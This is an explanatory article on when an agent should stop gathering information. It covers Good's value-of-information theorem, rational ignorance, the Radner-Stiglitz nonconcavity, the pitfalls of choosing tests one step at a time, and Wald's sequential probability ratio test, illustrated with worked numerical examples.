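# When to Stop Gathering Information: How to Tell That Ignoring Further Signals Is the Better Strategy

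## What stopping means and why it needs a reason

An agent who has to choose an action without knowing all the relevant facts can often look at one more piece of evidence first. A doctor can order another test before prescribing a drug, and a voter can read another manifesto before an election. To stop is to act on the evidence one already has instead of looking further. Statisticians, economists and philosophers who study when stopping is the better strategy start from a theorem that favours looking. Under fairly ordinary assumptions, an agent who can look at a piece of evidence for free never expects to lose by looking, and often expects to gain. The British statistician I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967. Looking is therefore the default, and an agent needs a reason to stop.

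### States, signals and beliefs

The *state* is the unknown fact on which the payoff of each action depends. For someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, the state is whether it will rain. The payoff, or utility, is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the agent. A *signal* is an observation whose probability depends on the state, such as a forecast of rain, which is more common before wet days than dry ones. The agent's *belief* is the probability it assigns to each possible state. The belief before a signal is the *prior*, and the belief after it is the *posterior*.

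Bayes' rule connects the two. If P(s) is the prior probability of state s, and P(x | s) is the probability of signal x in that state, then the posterior probability of s after signal x is

P(s | x) = P(s) P(x | s) / P(x),

where P(x) is the overall probability of the signal: the sum of P(s) P(x | s) over all the states.

The expected payoff of an action is the average of its payoffs in the different states, weighted by the agent's belief. An expected-utility maximiser takes the action with the highest expected payoff. The *value of information* of a signal is the expected payoff of acting after the signal minus the expected payoff of acting now, before deducting any cost of the signal. A *free signal* costs nothing to obtain or process.

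### The guessing problem

Suppose there are two equally likely states, A and B. The agent guesses which one holds and receives 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. Before guessing, it may buy signals for c each. Each signal points to A or B and is right 70% of the time in either state. Given the state, the signals are independent of one another.

Without a signal, the agent's expected payoff is at most 0.5. Suppose it buys one signal, which points to A. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of A is (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.7, so the agent guesses A and expects a payoff of 0.7. If the signal points to B, the same calculation applies to B, and the agent guesses B with the same expected payoff. The value of the first signal is therefore 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. An agent that can buy only this signal should buy it at any price below 0.2.

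A *decision region* is the set of beliefs at which a given action is best. In the example, guessing A is best whenever the probability of A is at least one half, and guessing B is best whenever it is at most one half. The agent starts on the border between the two regions, so a signal in either direction makes one guess better than the other.

### Good's theorem

By Good's theorem, a free signal never lowers the expected payoff of an agent who maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule. The signal raises the expected payoff if there is some chance that it will make another choice better than the agent's present one.

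The proof takes a few lines. Write u(a, s) for the payoff of action a in state s. An agent who acts now expects

maxₐ Σₛ P(s) u(a, s).

An agent who looks first will take the best action after each possible signal. Averaged over the signals, it expects

Σₓ P(x) maxₐ Σₛ P(s | x) u(a, s) = Σₓ maxₐ Σₛ P(s) P(x | s) u(a, s),

where the equality follows from Bayes' rule. In any one state the probabilities of all the possible signals add up to 1, so the payoff of acting now is the same as

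maxₐ Σₓ Σₛ P(s) P(x | s) u(a, s).

The last two expressions contain the same terms and differ only in where the maximum is taken. An agent who looks can take a different action after each signal, while an agent who acts now must choose one action for all of them. A sum of separate maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the sum, which completes the proof. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this step to tax policy, where a government that can give each region the tax regime that suits it best will raise total income at least as much as one that must impose the same regime everywhere.

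Ye explains the result in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* by counting plans. An agent in the guessing problem who does not look has two plans, to guess A or to guess B. An agent who looks at one signal has four: follow the signal, do the opposite, guess A regardless, or guess B regardless. These four include both original plans, so a free look cannot make the best available plan worse.

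The signal does not have to be very reliable to be worth having. In an example from Ahmed and Salow, a bettor can stake $1 on a horse to win $1, and can hear a tip first. Suppose the bettor thinks the tipster is equally likely to forecast a win or a loss. The bettor gives the horse a 60% chance of winning after a forecast of a win and a 30% chance after a forecast of a loss. Without the tip, the horse has a 45% chance, so the bettor doesn't bet and makes nothing. With the tip, the bettor bets half the time, at an expected profit of 20 cents, so the tip is worth 10 cents. If a forecast of a win raised the chance only to 40%, the bettor would not bet after either forecast, and the tip would be worth nothing.

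The gain is only an expected one, and true evidence can lead an agent to a worse result. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew, 2024) describes someone who thinks that sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying indoors is worth 8 in any weather. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, an average of 7, so this person plans to stay in. The person then learns that it is not raining, which raises the expected value of going out to 10. The person goes out, but it is windy, so the result is worth 6 instead of the 8 from staying in. Still, a person who can find out whether it is raining without giving anything up should do so. Finding out gains 6 if it is sunny, loses 2 if it is windy and changes nothing if it rains, for an average gain of 4/3. The chance that a signal will mislead is therefore no reason in itself to refuse it, because the expected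 value of looking already includes that chance.

Good wrote his note to answer a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer raised in 1957. Some philosophers held that a probability is a logical relation between a hypothesis and a body of evidence. On that view, the probability that a horse will win given only its jockey's name is as correct as the probability given everything known about the race. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer to bet on the fuller evidence. Good answered that the bettor who uses the fuller evidence has the higher expected payoff. He extended this to evidence the agent already holds. Consulting one's own records is also an observation, so the theorem supports using them too, provided that doing so takes negligible time, effort and money.

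Others had reached the idea earlier. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a very similar argument in 1931, about an agent who makes a long series of bets, as Torsell (2024) shows in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954) has a section on the value of observation, and Torsell credits the book with an independent proof. Good acknowledged the influence of Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer, whose *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) treated the value of sample information.

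The earliest version these historians know of is a two-page note from the 1920s by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who never published it. In Skyrms's reconstruction of the note in *The Value of Knowledge*, Ramsey drew a curve showing the expected payoff of the best action at each probability of some unknown proposition. A signal moves the agent's belief to one of two points, one on each side of the prior. Because the curve bends upwards, the straight line between those points on the curve passes above the curve at the prior, and the height of the gap is the value of the signal. In the guessing problem, the curve is a V with its lowest point at 0.5, where the two states are equally likely. One signal moves the probability of A to 0.7 or 0.3. The curve's height is 0.7 at both points, so the gap is again 0.2. Ramsey assumed that the agent can adjust actions smoothly, so his curve had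 no straight stretches and any relevant signal had a positive value. The V has two straight arms, one for each decision region, so a signal that is sure to leave the belief on the arm where it started is worth nothing.

### What the theorem assumes

Good's proof is valid, so if an agent would do better to refuse a signal that could change its choice, at least one of the proof's four assumptions must be false in that situation.

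The signal must cost nothing. Ahmed and Salow count money, time and lost opportunities as costs. Ye uses a stricter test, under which the cost is negligible only if neither making the observation nor its result affects the payoff of any outcome in any decision the agent will face. A medical result that would distress the patient therefore has a cost under Ye's test, even if the clinic charges nothing.

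The guarantee in Good's theorem requires that looking not change the state, the available actions or the behaviour of other agents. Skyrms illustrates this with a film in which Abbott has asked Costello to keep a match dry. When they need it, Costello is sure the match is dry because he lit it earlier to check. Looking can also hurt the agent if other people know about it and act differently as a result. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) points out that the guarantee can fail in games for this sort of reason.

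The agent must also be certain that it will update correctly and then choose the best action. Skyrms imagines a compulsive loser who draws the right conclusion from every experiment and then picks the worst action available. Such a person has good reason to avoid experiments. Ye mentions a more ordinary case, a person whose judgement suffers from too much evidence. Pettigrew adds the condition that what the agent learns must be true, and that exactly one of the things it might learn must be true in each state. Some philosophers think that blurred perception breaks this condition.

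Finally, the agent must rank actions by expected utility, using probabilities of states that do not depend on which action it takes. An agent may turn down a free signal if it follows a rival theory of rational choice that gives extra weight to bad outcomes or treats the agent's action as evidence about the state.

If all four of these assumptions hold, the value of the signal is either zero or positive. If it is positive, looking is strictly better than acting now. If it is zero, the agent can stop without loss, because its present choice will still be the best one after any signal it could receive. There are therefore only three good reasons to stop: the signal cannot change the choice, the signal costs at least as much as it is worth, or one of the other assumptions fails. The "signal" here can be a series of observations, in which the agent decides after each result whether to make another.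 This matters because a single observation may be worthless alone but useful as part of a series.

A search tends to continue unless there is a reason to stop. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) proves a version of the theorem for markets where buyers can inspect information before paying for it. According to the paper, buyers who can inspect at no cost will want to inspect more at every step.

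### Rational ignorance

In *Economic Theory of Political Action* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs centres a well-known argument about voters on cost. He begins with the general rule that a person should acquire a piece of information if its expected return is larger than its expected cost. The return is the improvement in the decision, and the cost is whatever else the person could have done with the same resources, especially the time. Even free data has a cost, because it takes time to absorb.

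Downs then applied the rule to elections. A well-informed voter is more likely to choose the party that would serve them best, but this changes who governs only if that one vote decides the election. Suppose that the better party would be worth $10,000 to a voter, and that the chance of casting the decisive vote is one in a million. Even perfect information about the parties is worth at most one cent, far too little to justify an evening's reading. Downs concluded that most citizens act rationally when they learn no more about politics than reaches them anyway through conversation, newspapers and the radio. Economists call this *rational ignorance*.

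Information could easily change how this voter votes, so it has some value, but that value is very small and does not justify the effort of getting it. Downs noted that the argument does not apply to people who enjoy following politics, expect a very close election, or want to sway other voters or lobby the government. The argument also covers only each voter's own gain, taking everyone else's behaviour as given. Downs thought most citizens might be considerably better off if the whole electorate were well informed, although none of them gains by being the only one to study.

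### Three claims about stopping

The claim that an agent should stop can mean three things, two of which involve dominance. A *strategy* is a complete plan for which signals to buy and what to do after each result. Its expected payoff in each state averages over the random signals and subtracts their cost. One strategy *strictly dominates* another if its expected payoff is higher in every state. It *weakly dominates* another if its expected payoff is at least as high in every state and higher in at least one. In the guessing problem, guessing A at once strictly dominates buying a signal and then guessing A whatever it shows, because buying the signal lowers the payoff by c in both states. If the seller charged only when the state was B, the dominance would be weak.

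A strategy may also be strictly dominated by a random mixture of others. In an example from *G5212*, Dean's (2017) lecture notes on game theory, the states are another player's two possible moves. One strategy yields 3 against the first move and 0 against the second, another yields 0 and 3, and a third yields 1 against both. Neither of the first two strictly dominates the third, but tossing a fair coin to choose between them does, because it yields 1.5 on average against either move.

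The weakest claim is that *stopping is best given present beliefs*. The *stopping region* is the set of beliefs for which acting now is at least as good as every plan that buys more signals. Suppose that signals in the guessing problem cost 0.1 each. An agent who is 95% sure of A should guess at once, since even certainty would add only 0.05. An agent who thinks the two states are equally likely should buy a signal, since one signal is worth 0.2. Downs's argument is of this kind, because it depends on how close the voter expects the election to be.

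A stronger claim is that *continuing is strictly dominated for a known kind of signal*. For every strategy that buys a signal, some strategy that buys none, possibly a randomised one, does better in every state. Whether the claim holds depends on the accuracy and price of the signals, but not on the agent's prior. At a price of 0.3, it holds for signals that are right 70% of the time but not for signals that are right 90% of the time, which are worth 0.4 to an undecided agent.

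The strongest claim is that *continuing is strictly dominated whatever the signals turn out to be*. An agent can establish this without knowing how reliable the signals are. At a price of 0.6, even a signal that revealed the state with certainty would leave the buyer with only 0.4, while guessing by coin toss gives an expected payoff of 0.5 in either state.

None of these claims means that the agent has a *strictly dominant strategy*, one that beats every other strategy in every state. At a price of 0.6, every plan that buys a signal is ruled out, but guessing A is still better in state A and guessing B is better in state B, so the agent needs its belief to choose between them.

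## Checking whether further signals could change the decision

An agent can stop without loss once it knows that no signals still available could change its choice. To check this, it needs to know the payoffs of its actions, its current belief, and the beliefs the signals could lead to. The check is simple for one signal but often goes wrong for several, because signals that could not change the choice individually may change it together.

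### The best payoff at each belief

De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, use an example with two states. One action pays 3 in state 1 and 0 in state 2. A safe action pays 2 in either state, and a third action pays 0 in state 1 and 2.5 in state 2. If p is the probability of state 2, the expected payoffs of these actions are 3(1 − p), 2 and 2.5p. Plotted against p, each is a straight line. The agent takes the action whose line is highest at its belief, so its best payoff is

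V(p) = max{3(1 − p), 2, 2.5p}.

The graph of V falls from 3 at p = 0 to 2 at p = 1/3, stays flat until p = 4/5, and then rises to 2.5 at p = 1. Each straight segment is a decision region, and the kinks at 1/3 and 4/5 mark the beliefs at which two actions are equally good.

As with Ramsey's curve, the value of a signal is the average height of V at the posteriors it could produce, minus the height at the prior. A signal therefore has no value if all its possible posteriors lie on the same straight stretch of V.

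Suppose the two states are equally likely, so that the safe action is best and pays 2. A signal that is right 60% of the time in either state moves p to 0.4 or 0.6. The safe action is still best at both, so the signal is worth 0. A signal that is right 90% of the time moves p to 0.1 or 0.9, where the best payoffs are 2.7 and 2.25. Their average is 2.475, so this signal is worth 0.475. A signal that is right 70% of the time moves p to 0.3 or 0.7. Only the move to 0.3 changes the action, and it raises the best payoff to 2.1, so the signal is worth 0.05. A signal can therefore have value even if most of its possible results would not change the choice.

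The size of a decision region depends on the agent's other options. Without the safe action, the agent in this example would choose the first action at p = 0.5 and expect 1.5. The signal that moves p to 0.4 or 0.6 would then be worth 0.15 instead of 0. *Making Information More Valuable* (Whitmeyer, 2026) describes a doctor who can either put a patient's injured hand in a cast or do nothing. If a sprain and a break are equally likely, even slight evidence helps the doctor choose. If the doctor can also prescribe stretching and exercises, a reasonable compromise when the diagnosis is uncertain, slight evidence becomes worthless. Adding surgery instead would not make slight evidence worthless. Surgery is best only when the doctor is confident of a displaced fracture, so it is not the best choice at beliefs where doing nothing and casting the hand are about equally good.

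### The condition for zero value

De Lara and Gossner prove that a signal has no value exactly when every action that is optimal now stays optimal under every posterior the signal can produce. Their *confidence set* is the set of beliefs under which all those actions stay optimal. In their example, the confidence set for a prior of 1/2 runs from 1/3 to 4/5.

This agrees with Good's theorem and also shows that a tie between actions after the signal counts in favour of stopping. A signal that moves p from 0.5 to exactly 1/3 or 2/3 is worth nothing, because at 1/3 the safe action is still as good as any other.

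An agent who is undecided at the prior has a much smaller confidence set. The first action and the safe action are both optimal only at p = 1/3, so any signal that moves the belief from there is worth something. If a signal moves p up or down by a small amount ε with equal probability, the best payoff rises by 3ε after the downward move and does not change after the upward one, so the signal is worth 1.5ε.

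The agent needs to check only one of the actions that are optimal at the prior. Suppose two actions tie at the prior and one of them is optimal after every result. The other can't do better after any result, and the two do equally well on average, so they must tie after every result.

The check also requires less knowledge than an exact valuation, because the agent has to know which posteriors are possible but not how probable each one is.

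If the agent can adjust its action by small steps, further signals can usually change the decision. De Lara and Gossner give the example of a person deciding whether to insure a valuable good, and for how much. The insurer charges a fixed fee, so below a certain probability of loss (about one third, with their numbers) the person buys no insurance. Slight news about the risk is then worth nothing, because even bad news would not lead to a purchase. Above the threshold, the person buys more cover as the risk rises, so any news leads to some adjustment and has some value. If the news moves the probability by a small amount ε, that value is proportional to ε². Exactly at the threshold, it is proportional to ε, which is much larger.

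### When a little information is worth nothing

In 1984 the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed that the first small amount of information often has no value at the margin, even if a larger amount is valuable. In the guessing problem, suppose the agent is 70% sure of A and can consult a signal that is right with probability q. If q is 0.7 or less, the agent should guess A whatever the signal shows, so the signal is worth nothing. If q is higher, the agent should follow the signal, which is worth q − 0.7. Improving the signal's accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 therefore brings no benefit.

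Economists call this a *nonconcavity*, because the value of information does not show diminishing returns from the start. Suppose the agent can choose any accuracy and pays k for each unit above 0.5, so that a perfect signal costs 0.5k. A perfect signal is worth 0.3, so the agent should buy one if k is below 0.6 and buy nothing if k is above 0.6, but it should never buy a signal of middling accuracy.

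Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, set out the conditions for the general result that the marginal value of information is zero at θ = 0. Here θ measures the amount of information, and at θ = 0 the signal carries none. Radner and Stiglitz assumed that there are finitely many states and possible signals, and that the probability of each signal in each state changes smoothly as θ rises from zero. They also assumed that some optimal plan changes continuously with θ, starting at θ = 0 from a single action that the agent takes whatever the signal.

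The reason is that information produces a gain only if the signal probabilities differ between states and the agent's action differs between signals. When θ is slightly above zero, the probabilities differ slightly between states, but this doesn't matter if the agent takes the same action after every signal. The agent may also vary its action slightly with the signal, but because the original action was already optimal, this has almost no effect by itself. The gain comes from the product of these two small changes, which is much smaller than either.

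Chade and Schlee give examples in which the result fails, including one where the agent is indifferent between actions at the prior. In the guessing problem at even odds, for instance, a signal that is right with probability 0.5 + θ is worth θ, even when θ is close to zero. *Free Information Acquisition* (2023) points out that such exact indifference should be uncommon in real life.

Rare but decisive signals are a more important exception. Suppose the agent is 70% sure of A, and a test has a small chance θ of proving B if B is true and otherwise shows nothing. The test is worth 0.3θ, which is positive for any θ above zero. De Lara and Gossner find the same contrast between two ways of watching for a short time. An agent well inside its confidence set gains nothing at the margin from the first moments of a noisy continuous measurement, because its belief moves only slightly. If it is instead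 waiting for an event that happens more often in one state than in the other, the first moments have value, provided a single occurrence would move its belief out of the confidence set. An agent should therefore judge a signal by how far its most surprising result could move the belief, even if the signal is usually uninformative.

In *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, De Lara and Gilotte (2007) prove that the first small amount of information has zero marginal value, whatever the agent's payoffs, if the average movement of the belief shrinks faster than the amount of information, θ, as θ approaches zero. If the movement does not shrink that fast, the marginal value is positive in at least one decision problem.

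Chade and Schlee prove that changing the units in which θ measures information cannot remove the difficulty that nonconcavity creates for a buyer if the first unit is worth nothing at the margin and costs something. The kind of signals that become available as θ grows does matter. If θ counts repeated measurements with normally distributed errors, the first small amount can have positive value. Even then, returns need not diminish, and Chade and Schlee construct a problem in which each further measurement is worth more than the last. Frazier and Powell (2010), in *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information*, studied an agent who must divide a budget of measurements among several alternatives to choose the best. They found that returns do diminish once each alternative has had enough measurements. Before that point, an agent with many identical alternatives often does better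 to ignore some of them completely than to measure them all equally.

Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, showed that the nonconcavity disappears if the agent can choose which kind of information to get. He measures the amount of information by how far the posteriors lie from the prior on average, for example by the average fall in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. For each amount, the agent picks the signal that is best for its own decision. The value of information then has diminishing (or at worst constant) returns throughout, and the first small amount has a positive marginal value. The proof relies on mixing, since an agent limited to a tenth of the information in a thorough investigation can run the whole investigation with probability one tenth and get a tenth of its value. If the signal is instead the least useful one of each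 amount, the first small amount is worthless at almost every prior, as long as the number of actions is finite.

An agent may therefore be right to ignore a weak, fixed signal but wrong to ignore an equally small amount of information that it could focus on the results that matter.

### Signals that are worthless alone and valuable together

The most common error in applying the zero-value condition is to stop because the *next* signal could not change the decision. Suppose the agent in the guessing problem has seen one signal, which pointed to A, and now gives A a probability of 0.7. If a second signal also points to A, the probability rises to about 0.845. If it points to B, the two signals cancel and the probability returns to 0.5, so A is still as good a guess as B. The second signal on its own is therefore worth 0.

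Now suppose the agent can see two more signals. With probability 0.21 both point to B, which lowers the probability of A to 0.3. The agent then guesses B and is right 70% of the time, instead of 30% if it guessed A. The two signals are therefore worth 0.21 × 0.4 = 0.084. They cost 0.03 each, so an agent that skipped the first because it was worthless on its own would miss a net gain of at least 0.024.

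Returns stay uneven as the number of further signals grows. A third signal adds nothing to the first two, but four together are worth 0.137 and six are worth 0.174. Odd-numbered signals add nothing because they can at most bring the agent to a tie.

In a more extreme case, neither of two signals carries any information without the other. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) gives an example based on the logical operation XOR. Two experts each see one of two independent fair coin tosses, and the unknown quantity is 1 if the tosses differ and 0 if they match. Seeing one toss leaves the probability of a 1 at one half, but seeing both reveals the quantity and reduces the expected squared error of an estimate from 1/4 to zero. In the guessing problem, a pair of signals like this would be worth 0.5, the most any information could be worth.

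The error matters in practice because many systems for choosing tests follow the *one-step rule*, which is to stop as soon as the next signal alone is worth less than it costs. In *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013, first published in 1991) noted that designers of medical expert systems used this rule because the number of possible test sequences grows exponentially. They warned that the rule can halt a diagnosis even when a pair of tests would be worth its combined cost.

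Their model covers a choice between acting and not acting on a hypothesis, such as treating a patient for a disease. If C is the harm from treating a healthy patient and B is the benefit from treating a sick one, the doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds C / (C + B). If C is 1 and B is 4, the threshold is 1/5, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose a patient's odds of disease are 1 to 16. Each of two tests is positive for 60% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones, and the results are independent given the patient's condition. One positive result triples the odds to 3 to 16, which is still below the threshold of 4 to 16. Two positive results raise the odds to 9 to 16, so the doctor should treat. Either test alone has no value because it can't change the decision, but the pair has an expected value of about 0.047 on the same scale as B and C.

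Heckerman and colleagues proposed a partial remedy for cases where no single test is worth its cost. The system ranks the tests by value minus cost, then values the top two together, the top three, and so on. If any of these sets is worth its cost, the system recommends the first test and repeats the calculation after the result. For large sets, they used a normal approximation to avoid adding up every combination of results.

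The method can still miss a good pair of tests. Suppose the two tests in the example cost 0.020 and 0.024, and a third test, unrelated to the disease, costs 0.022. The useless test ranks between the useful ones, so the method never evaluates the useful pair without it. The method stops because all three tests together cost more than they are worth.

It is unclear how much the one-step rule worsens real diagnoses. Heckerman and colleagues found little research on the question. In the one empirical study they cite, from 1968, the rule did not significantly reduce the accuracy of a program for diagnosing congenital heart disease.

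However, an agent that always picks the most useful next observation has no general guarantee of doing well when the goal is a better decision. For many measures of information, each observation helps less the more one already has, a property called *submodularity*. The agent is then guaranteed at least 63% of the best possible result for the same number of observations. Krause and Guestrin (2014) prove in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* that the value of information for a decision lacks this property, even if the signals are independent given the state, because, they explain, an agent may need several observations before it changes its action.

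For the same reason, a signal expected later can make it worth buying one now. *Free Information Acquisition* explains that the promise of free information can lead an agent to acquire more information than it otherwise would. An agent that is 70% sure of A and expects one free signal tomorrow should pay up to 0.084 for another today, but it would pay nothing if no free signal were coming.

### Sources that make each other more valuable

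Suppose an agent has a finite number of actions, and one source cannot change the agent's decision because every posterior from that source lies in the present decision region. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) prove in *All Substitution Is Local* that consulting this source either raises the average value of another source or leaves it unchanged.

Good's theorem suggests why. Seeing both sources is worth at least as much as seeing only the second. Since the first source is worth nothing alone, the value of the second after the agent has seen the first equals the value of both together.

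Their example has three states, with probabilities 1/11, 2/11 and 8/11. One action yields 12, 0 and 3 in the three states, another yields 0, 12 and 3, and a safe action yields 3, 3 and 9. The safe action is best at the start. The first source gives evidence about whether state 1 holds, and neither of its results would change the action. The second source gives evidence about whether state 2 holds. It could lead the agent to switch to the action that yields 12 in that state, and alone it is worth 3/44, or about 0.068. After the agent consults the first source, the average value of the second rises to 15/176, or about 0.085. If the first source indicates that state 1 is unlikely, the remaining doubt is mostly between states 2 and 3, which the second source distinguishes well.

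Suppose the first source is free and the second costs 0.08. An agent gains by looking at the first and then buying the second if the first points away from state 1. Yet neither source seems worth consulting on its own, since the first cannot change the action and the second costs more than the 0.068 it is worth alone.

Shah and colleagues also prove a converse, that one source can reduce the value of another only if some result of the first would move the agent's belief into a different decision region. With probabilities of 5/12, 5/12 and 1/6, each of the same two sources is worth 2.5 alone, because each helps to decide between the two risky actions. After the agent has seen the first, the second is worth only 3/32. An agent can therefore reasonably lose interest in a source because another has already settled the choice between the same two actions, but not if the other source left its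 choice unchanged.

### Testing all the remaining signals together

The correct test treats all the remaining signals as one large signal. By Good's theorem, an agent that sees all of them for free expects to do at least as well as one that sees only some, however those are chosen. If the whole set is worth nothing, then every plan that uses part of it is also worth nothing. The agent can therefore stop if no possible combination of results would make another action strictly better than its present one.

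If there are two states and the signals are independent given the state, an agent can easily check whether further signals could change its decision. It supposes that each remaining signal gives the result least favorable to its current action, and updates on all of these results together. If the current action is still optimal, no other combination of results could change the decision. If the current action is optimal at intermediate beliefs, with a different action optimal on either side, like the safe action in De Lara and Gossner's example, the agent has to check twice, once with the results that most favor each state.

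In the guessing problem, an agent can check this by counting. Signals for A and B cancel out one for one, so an agent that has seen k more signals for A than for B will prefer B only after at least k + 1 further signals for B. It can stop if k or fewer signals remain. With ten signals in all, an agent that has seen five for A and two for B can stop, because the last three could at most produce a tie. An agent that has seen four for A and two for B cannot yet rule out a change, although the next signal has no value on its own.

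When signals depend on each other, the agent has to use their joint probabilities. In the XOR example, neither coin toss shifts the odds alone, so an agent that combined the two results as if they were independent would wrongly conclude that the pair was useless. Krause and Guestrin show that computing the exact value of a set of observations is intractable in general, even in some models with a simple structure. The agent can sometimes avoid this computation by checking whether the same action is best in every state it still considers possible. If so, even a signal that revealed the state with certainty would not change the decision, and the agent can ignore all other signals without examining them.

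Even a very small chance that the decision would change is enough to fail this test. With a lead of three signals for A and four signals left, the agent would change its guess only if all four pointed to B. The probability of that is about 2.5%, and the four signals together are worth about 0.01. If the supply of signals is unlimited, the agent can never use this test to stop, because a long enough run of signals for B would outweigh any lead. It then needs to compare what the signals are worth with what they cost.

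## Working out the stopping point when signals cost something

An agent should stop gathering signals when further signals are worth no more than they cost. Statisticians worked out a general way to determine when to stop during the Second World War, when the US Navy wanted to shorten its ammunition tests.

### The Navy's testing problem

The economist Milton Friedman and the statistician W. Allen Wallis worked in the Statistical Research Group, a wartime team at Columbia University. Coleman's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* draws on Friedman's memoirs to describe how the Navy compared two projectile designs by firing them in pairs and noting which did better each time. Statisticians told the Navy to fix the number of rounds in advance, for example at 1,000. If the first design won more than 53% of the rounds, the Navy could regard it as superior. If it won fewer than 47%, the Navy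 could regard the second as superior, and any result in between was inconclusive. A Navy captain objected that this could be wasteful, because an experienced officer might see after a few hundred rounds that the new design was clearly worse, or far better than anyone had hoped.

Wallis and Friedman realised that a test slightly less efficient than the standard one at full length might still be better overall because it usually ended early. They doubted that they could work out the mathematics, so they took the idea to their colleague Abraham Wald. In Wallis's account, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020), Wald was unenthusiastic at first. He phoned the next day to say that the idea made sense, but that he expected such tests to be less powerful than existing ones. The day after, he phoned again to say that he had found such tests, that they were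 more powerful, and that he could explain how to make them.

Factory inspectors already used a simpler version of Wald's method. According to the encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis*, Dodge and Romig began work in 1929 on schemes in which an inspector took a second sample from a batch only if the first was inconclusive. Bartky extended this to many stages in 1943. Wald's method let the tester decide after each observation whether to stop.

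### The sequential probability ratio test

Wald's test chooses between two hypotheses, each of which gives a probability for every possible observation. After n observations, the tester computes the likelihood ratio

R = [f₁(x₁) × … × f₁(xₙ)] / [f₀(x₁) × … × f₀(xₙ)],

where f₁(x) and f₀(x) are the probabilities of observation x under the two hypotheses. The tester accepts hypothesis 1 once R reaches an upper limit, accepts hypothesis 0 once R falls to a lower limit, and otherwise takes another observation. The limits control the error rates. To keep both kinds of error at about 5%, the tester sets them at 19 and 1/19.

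In the guessing problem, each signal for A multiplies the likelihood ratio by 7/3 and each signal for B divides it by 7/3, so the ratio depends only on the *lead*, the number of signals for the favoured state minus the number for the other. With limits of 10 and 1/10, the agent would stop at a lead of three, because (7/3)² is about 5.4 and (7/3)³ is about 12.7.

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that any other test of the same two hypotheses with error probabilities no higher than the sequential test's needs at least as many observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. In the guessing problem, an agent who stops at a lead of three guesses right 92.7% of the time and uses 6.4 signals on average. An agent who fixes the number of signals in advance and follows the majority would need 13 to match that accuracy.

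The theorem applies only to the average number of signals, and only when one of the two hypotheses is true. If the signals were fair coin tosses unrelated to the state, the agent would need nine on average to reach a lead of three.

The theorem also takes the acceptable error rates as given, so it doesn't determine how accurate the test should be. Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, treated the question as a repeated choice between stopping to act and paying to sample again, where wrong actions also have a cost. They described the best solution under very general assumptions and explicitly solved the case of two actions and a constant price per observation. The error rate then follows from the payoffs, the price and the prior.

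### Comparing action with one more signal

Let u(p) be the expected payoff of the best action at belief p, and let V(p) be the highest expected payoff the agent can achieve from p if it may also buy signals at c each. Then

V(p) = max{u(p), E[V(p′)] − c},

where p′ is the posterior after the next signal and E is the average over that signal's possible results. The agent should stop when the first term is at least as large as the second. This kind of formula is a *recursion*, because V appears on both sides. The value after the next signal already includes the option of buying more. Money already spent on signals does not appear, since the agent can't recover it by stopping or by continuing.

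The agent can solve the recursion by first supposing that it may buy no more signals, then at most one, then at most two, and so on. With no signals left, the value is u(p). With at most k left, it is

Vₖ(p) = max{u(p), E[Vₖ₋₁(p′)] − c}.

As k increases, Vₖ(p) rises towards V(p).

Suppose signals in the guessing problem cost 0.02 and the agent has a lead of one for A, so A has a probability of 0.7. If only one more signal is available, the agent should guess now, because that signal would not raise its expected accuracy. If two more are available, the agent should buy the first. With probability 0.58, this signal points to A, and the agent stops with an accuracy of 0.845. With probability 0.42, it points to B and returns the agent to even odds, where buying the last signal gives an expected payoff of 0.68. The expected payoff from buying the first signal is therefore 0.58 × 0.845 + 0.42 ×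 0.68 − 0.02 = 0.756. With no limit on the number of signals, it rises to 0.819.

With the same belief, it can therefore be right to stop near a deadline but to continue when there is plenty of time. If each signal costs the same and the supply is unlimited, the right choice depends only on the belief.

### The shape of the stopping region

The stopping region has a separate part for each action the agent might take after stopping. Each part is *convex*, which means that if it contains two beliefs, it also contains every belief between them.

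To see why, compare guessing A now with some fixed plan for buying signals. Each has a fixed expected payoff in each state, so the difference between their expected payoffs at belief p is the average of the differences in the two states, weighted by the states' probabilities. This average is a straight line in p, so if guessing A is at least as good as the plan at two beliefs, it is at least as good at every belief between them. The same is true for every other plan, so if guessing A now is best at both beliefs, it is best at every belief between them.

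The whole stopping region need not be convex. In the guessing problem it usually consists of two intervals, one near certainty of A and one near certainty of B, and the agent should buy signals at beliefs between them. With a safe third action, as in De Lara and Gossner's example, there may be another interval around the beliefs where the safe action is best. The agent only needs to find the ends of these intervals. Raising the price of signals widens the intervals, because it makes every plan that buys signals worse without changing the payoff of acting now.

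Wald and Wolfowitz (1950), in *Bayes Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, proved convexity for a wide range of problems, including those with infinitely many possible decisions. Their earlier proof about the likelihood ratio test had relied on a special case of this result.

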